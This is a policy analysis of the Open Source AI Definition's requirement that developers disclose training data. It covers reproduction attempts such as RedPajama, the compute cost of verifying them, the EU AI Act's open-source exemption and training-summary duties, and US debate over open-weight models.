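LLaMA's report would not have met the Open Source AI Definition, which requires the complete code for processing and filtering data. With that code, the RedPajama team could have answered most of its questions. The project is therefore evidence that one paragraph per data source is too little, but it does not show that data information can never work.

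RedPajama arguably met the "same recipe" standard, even with its guesswork. The hospital in the OSI's example would also meet it, because it follows another hospital's procedure with its own patients' scans. This reading fits the OSI's examples best, and it is the only one that makes sense for data that can't be shared. It fits the wording less well, because the definition calls for an equivalent *system*. If the second hospital has a tenth as many patients, it could follow the recipe and still get a model that misses twice as many tumours, which a doctor would not call equivalent.

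More recent work shows that academics can at least run an open recipe. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers trained a one-billion-parameter variant of OLMo 2 and released the code, the checkpoints and their changes to the training data. They describe the run as fully reproducible. But they deliberately altered the data to run several experiments at once, and were not trying to match the original. Like the Pythia and LLaMA projects, theirs used data that people could download. None of the three tests the case the OSI most needed the clause for, in which the builder has a description of the data and must find comparable data elsewhere.

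### What a full check would cost

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the training code performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model the size of RedPajama's therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

The run would take about 29,000 hours on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or just under five days on 256 of them. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $88,000. A university or a company could pay that to settle an important dispute, but a volunteer reviewer could not. Measuring the spread between seeds with ten runs would cost nearly $900,000.

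Larger models cost far more to train. Assuming 15 trillion training tokens, a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would need 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $190 million at the same price. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if this one used 30 billion, the cost would fall to between $5 million and $6 million. These figures exclude failed runs, staff and data collection.

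Hatta accepts that it is unreasonable to demand full reproduction of a trillion-parameter model at 2026 prices, and proposes several ways to make checking practical. Developers would declare in advance how much numerical difference to tolerate and which statistical test to apply. An independent consortium would retrain models, starting with small ones, and publish the results, much as volunteers already do checks on ordinary software. For large models, it could repeat only parts of the training run. A checker would load one of the developer's saved checkpoints, train it on the next stretch of data, and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

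Spot checks of this kind would take much less compute, and Pythia would suit them well because it has 154 checkpoints per run. But the checks require the original data in the original order. Hatta says explicitly that the definition's data information is not enough for exact reproduction, so the proposal would help least with the systems whose data is hardest to inspect.

### Missing data and vanishing data

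Even a successful rebuild might not reveal that a developer had left something off the list. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether the developer used the listed data and whether the list is complete. An auditor can investigate the first by checking whether the model finds the listed data more predictable than similar text from outside the training set. Completeness is much harder to establish, because the auditor has to guess which unlisted documents to test for. A model may also have memorised a document without ever reproducing it, and the same text often appears in several sources.

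If someone trained a model on only the listed data and got the published weights bit for bit, the developer almost certainly used nothing else of consequence. Requiring identical weights is the least practical of the four standards, but it is the only one that would reliably expose an omission. Requiring similar scores would not, because hidden data is only one possible explanation for a gap like RedPajama's.

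Developers also have a motive to disclose too little about their training data. Shen and colleagues, writing about disclosure laws, point out that an honest account can invite copyright and privacy lawsuits that cost more than the penalty for saying too little. They compare such laws with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later gave up random sampling. Those labels were inaccurate even though inspectors had laboratories and legal powers. The Open Source AI Definition is voluntary and has no inspectors, so it is unlikely to do better with lists of training data.

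Complete lists also go out of date. The OSI's FAQ acknowledges that public data can "degrade" as links break, and leaves it to "different communities" to develop standards and tools for handling this. Until they do, the description is the fallback for data that has disappeared.

RedPajama shows the limits of that fallback. Its team at first included Books3, a collection of books that was one of LLaMA's sources, then took it down over copyright. Later builders know exactly which collection is missing, but they don't have the books. Wikipedia was easier to replace, because the team could use a dump from March 2023 instead of Meta's from the summer of 2022. Hashes would reveal that a file had changed, but they could not restore the old version. The dependable remedy is to keep a copy, as van der Wal and colleagues did when they released their tokenised, pre-shuffled datasets, but developers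 often have no right to do so.

### The Model Openness Framework

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes how the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework divides a model into code, data and documentation, and grades it by which components the developer has released under open licences. Nobody has to judge whether a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. The framework has 17 components and three classes: Class III (Open Model), Class II (Open Tooling) and Class I (Open Science). Class I is the most complete and requires the raw training datasets, intermediate checkpoints and log files.

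*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), recommends the framework as the reference standard for judging the openness of AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods. No AI system had yet received that recognition.

A checklist still takes work to complete. The OSI built its own from the framework's components, and its volunteers got stuck on it. A grade also does not settle who may use the term "open source", which the OSI treats as a yes-or-no matter. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 received a Class III rating in January 2025 although its developer had not disclosed the training data.

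Requiring Class I would make it clear whether a system passes, but it would bring back the rule that the OSI rejected in 2024. A hospital that withheld its patients' scans could never qualify, however well it described them. If a description can replace the scans, someone has to decide whether the description is good enough.

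## What the test has meant for open-weight policy, 2024 to 2026

The label "open source AI" matters more when laws or budgets depend on it. Some governments fund open source AI development, and the European Union's AI Act exempts providers of open source models from several duties. The AI Act doesn't use the OSAID's definition. If such a law did, the equivalence test would exclude most open-weight models.

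### What the AI Act waives

The Act has a set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Large language models are the main example. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that places such a model on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems;
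- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The open source exemption removes the two documentation duties and the need for a representative, but the copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* sets this out article by article.

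To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it without payment. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The conditions do not include data information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that a free licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, and give this as the reason for keeping the summary compulsory. The Act therefore separates whether a model is open source from what its developer must disclose about the data, whereas under the OSAID a model's open-source status depends on that disclosure.

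The two standards also differ on licences. Both rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The Commission tolerates safety-oriented restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate, while the OSAID requires freedom to use the system for any purpose. The Commission is stricter about charging money. A provider that charges for its model generally loses the exemption, whereas open source licences have always let developers charge for copies.

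Size matters as well. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is more than 10²³ operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the exemption disappears however open the model is. The formula used earlier for training costs (6 × parameters × tokens) gives a sense of where models fall:

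| Model | Training compute | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | Below the threshold for general-purpose models |
| 30 billion parameters used per token, 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Exemption available |
| 1 trillion parameters used per token, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁵ | Systemic risk, so no exemption |

These figures are approximate, partly because the systemic-risk threshold also includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. The hospital in the OSI's example isn't in the table because a system that only looks for tumours in scans is not a general-purpose model. This exemption therefore doesn't help the kind of developer for whom the OSI most needed the data clause.

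Under the waiver, a company that builds on another provider's model could be entitled to know less about the training data if it can download the model than if it can only rent it. Providers of closed models must give such companies documentation covering the type and provenance of the training data and how they curated it, while providers of exempt open-weight models are excused. This is a good argument for making data information a condition of the exemption, since public disclosure would then replace the private documentation.

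### Two meanings of "sufficiently detailed"

The training summary and the OSAID's data clause use the same phrase but serve different people. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the summary mainly as a way to help people exercise their rights. A newspaper, for example, could use it to find out whether a developer scraped its site. The notice also mentions researchers and companies that integrate the model, but the summary is not meant to let anyone rebuild the model.

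| | Training summary (AI Act) | Data information (OSAID) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help people enforce copyright, privacy and other rights | Let someone build a substantially equivalent system |
| Main audience | Rights holders and people whose data the developer used | A skilled person |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest | A list of all of them, with where to get them |
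| Scraped websites | A description, and the top 10% of domains by volume (less for small firms) | A complete description, and a list of all that is publicly available |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else | A complete description, and directions for getting it if others can |
| Selection and filtering | Measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content | A complete description and the code |
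| Enforcer | The AI Office | None |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The summary would be of little help to someone trying to build a substantially equivalent system. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They do not have to disclose the proportions of their sources. The RedPajama team struggled to rebuild LLaMA's dataset from Meta's report even though it knew roughly how much text Meta had kept from Common Crawl.

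The Commission left these details out on purpose. Under the recital behind the duty, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the Commission should take account of trade secrets. Providers may disclose more, but one that completes only the required fields would almost certainly fail the OSAID's data clause.

The Commission settled what "sufficiently detailed" means by creating a form for providers to fill in. It first received more than 430 responses to a consultation in 2024, then took further comments from 111 stakeholders. Companies had a say in the level of detail, as one participant in the OSI's forum had predicted. But providers can now see what they must fill in, and the AI Office can check whether they have done so without judging whether anyone could build anything from the answers.

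### The law and the practice by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the Act shortly before the fines could be imposed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. The regulation postponed many duties for high-risk systems and widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models remain in place, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted. In October, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still listed the training summary among providers' duties.

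Few providers complied at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only four labelled public summaries by 20 January 2026, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission could not impose fines until more than six months later, so the search only shows how providers behaved before enforcement.

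The researchers scored the summaries against 242 criteria, with one person marking and another checking. They also scored a fifth document, a "Data Summary" that Microsoft posted with its open-weight model Phi-4. It resembled the Commission's template, but Microsoft did not say it was meant to meet the Act. Phi-4 predates August 2025, so Microsoft was not yet obliged to publish one.

It is useful to check that document against the OSAID's data clause, item by item:

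- **A complete description of the data.** Blankvoort and colleagues found the document sparse, with whole sections missing. In answer to a question about training on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".
- **A list of public data and where to get it.** The section on public datasets scored 3.7% for transparency and zero for usefulness. The section on scraped data scored zero for both.
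- **A list of data available from third parties.** The section on private datasets scored 54% for transparency, but the template asks for far less here than the OSAID does.

Based on this document alone, Phi-4 fails the data clause, and that is clear without deciding what "substantially equivalent" means. The same is probably true of most open-weight models. The test is difficult to apply only when a developer has made a serious attempt at disclosure.

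Bria 3.2, an image model from Bria AI, shows how far the two standards can diverge. Bria AI says it trained the model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about that kind of data. The model's summary earned a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness. An artist could learn from such a summary whether Bria AI had scraped the web, but a skilled person would learn almost nothing from it about how to build a similar model.

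Fine-tuned models leave another gap, because a developer who substantially modifies someone else's model has to summarise only the data used for the modification. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, published a summary for its Bielik model, which it fine-tuned from a Mistral model. The researchers found no summary from Mistral, so readers could learn only what data SpeakLeash had added. The OSAID requires a description of *all* the training data, which a developer who starts from another company's weights usually cannot supply.

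### Should legislators use the equivalence test?

The OSI presents its definition partly as protection for laws like the AI Act. Jordan Maris, its EU policy analyst, argued in 2025 that governments were writing special provisions for open source into AI legislation, often without clearly defining the term. If companies can use it as a marketing buzzword, they can benefit from these provisions without providing the openness that justifies them. Maris pointed to models advertised as open source whose licences restrict commercial use or the number of users.

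The Commission's guidelines deal with those licences without any data test. The Open Source Initiative's stronger argument is that developers who build on a model need information about its training data to check for bias, copyright problems and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training set. To meet this need, the Act requires closed providers to share documentation with such developers, which makes the waiver for open-weight providers harder to defend.

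But the equivalence test would be an awkward fix, because a provider needs to know on the day of release whether it is exempt. Under the current conditions, it can find out by reading its licence and checking that it has published the weights and the other required information. The OSAID would require it to predict a regulator's judgement on equivalence, and it might lose the exemption if one of its public datasets later went offline.

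Laws also use terms that require judgement. Under the Commission's guidelines, a safety restriction must be "proportionate", and the training summary has to be "sufficiently detailed". These terms are workable because the Commission can interpret them and the Court of Justice of the European Union can overrule it, whereas nobody rules on what the OSAID's terms mean.

A legislature that wanted data information could have a regulator collect it. The simplest way would be to turn the OSAID's three compulsory items into a form and drop the equivalence test. Providers would then know what to disclose, but they could complete the form and still leave out the detail that a builder most needs.

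Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, presents a framework that treats openness as a gradient. It describes the openness of a system's data, code, weights and documentation separately, and deliberately does not prescribe one correct level. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, builders and policy experts, in which the OSI also took part. Mozilla's support for a gradient is notable because it had praised the OSAID at its launch, although a company can consistently want both a definition and a more detailed vocabulary.

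Treating openness as a gradient suits legislation in one way, because a law can name the components it requires. The AI Act already does this by listing weights, architecture and usage information. But an exemption either applies or doesn't, so legislators who use a gradient must still choose a cut-off. The OSI would set it at its own definition.

### The United States: a debate about weights

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on powerful AI models "with widely available model weights". The wording avoided the argument over what counts as open source. It also suited the agency's question, which was about the benefits and risks when anyone can obtain a model's weights.

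The Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024) answered largely in terms of open source AI. It urged federal policymakers to encourage open source models "to the greatest extent possible" and to work with organisations like the OSI on a single recognised definition. Its main evidence was open source software, where it credited a shared definition with supporting an ecosystem worth an estimated $8.8 trillion. The letter is dated 27 March 2024, when the draft OSAID had no equivalence test. The letter also left open whether the training data, the weights or both should count as a model's source code.

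The letter lists benefits that depend on different kinds of openness. Startups need only the weights to save money by fine-tuning a model. Regulators and journalists can test a downloaded model for discrimination, but they would often need to know about the training data to find out why it discriminates. The Open Source Initiative credited all these benefits to "open source AI" without showing how much the data contributed. This made the case for open source look stronger than the case for weights alone.

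By September 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was separating open source and open-weight models more carefully. On 15 September, its post *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supported calls for the United States to develop more open models. The OSI supported these calls with the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University for which the OSI is the policy lead. The post covered open source and open-weight models together, and its reasons were competition, local control and lower costs, most of which a user gets from the weights.

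The next day the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a post on why open source is better than open weights. The OSI wrote that the case for open weights "has been made" and that policymakers now needed to learn the difference. The two posts are compatible, because the OSI wants governments to support both kinds of model but to call only one of them open source. The equivalence test therefore does not determine which models the OSI thinks governments should encourage.

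The test is even less useful to a government that wants to limit what people can do with a model. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs its weights and enough hardware to run it, and has little use for a list of the websites in its training set. Releasing a model's weights spreads the same capabilities whether the model passes the OSAID or its developer hides all the training data. Good data information could help a rival train a similar model, but that takes far more money and skill than downloading one.

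The AI Act handles transparency and systemic risk separately. Its transparency rules require a training summary for every general-purpose model. Its systemic-risk rules are based on capability and require evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, whether or not the model is open source. A developer who released a very large model with perfect data information would still have to meet all of these requirements. For systemic-risk rules, "open-weight" is a more useful term than "open source" because it identifies the release that a developer cannot take back.

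### The definition under discussion

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) scheduled the first of its Open Source AI Salons on the definition's future for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh, after the All Things Open conference, and another for 27 October in Barcelona. In its invitation, *Open Source AI Salon*, the OSI promised to examine the definition's impact and "shape its practical application across sectors". It reported in November that it had held the Raleigh salon.

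During the drafting in 2024, much of the argument took place on a public forum, where anyone could see who had asked for which change to the data clause. The Open Source Initiative runs the salons under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Raleigh invitation asked recipients not to share the registration link, though they could suggest colleagues. Company lawyers and officials may speak more freely in such a setting, but the salons will not leave a public record of who asked for which change.

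The OSI hopes to learn where participants agree and disagree, and to use their views in its research and policy work. It has not announced a date for a new version. A legislature that cited the definition in the meantime would have to decide whether it meant version 1.0 or whatever the OSI adopts next, and the second choice would let a private organisation change who qualifies for a legal exemption.
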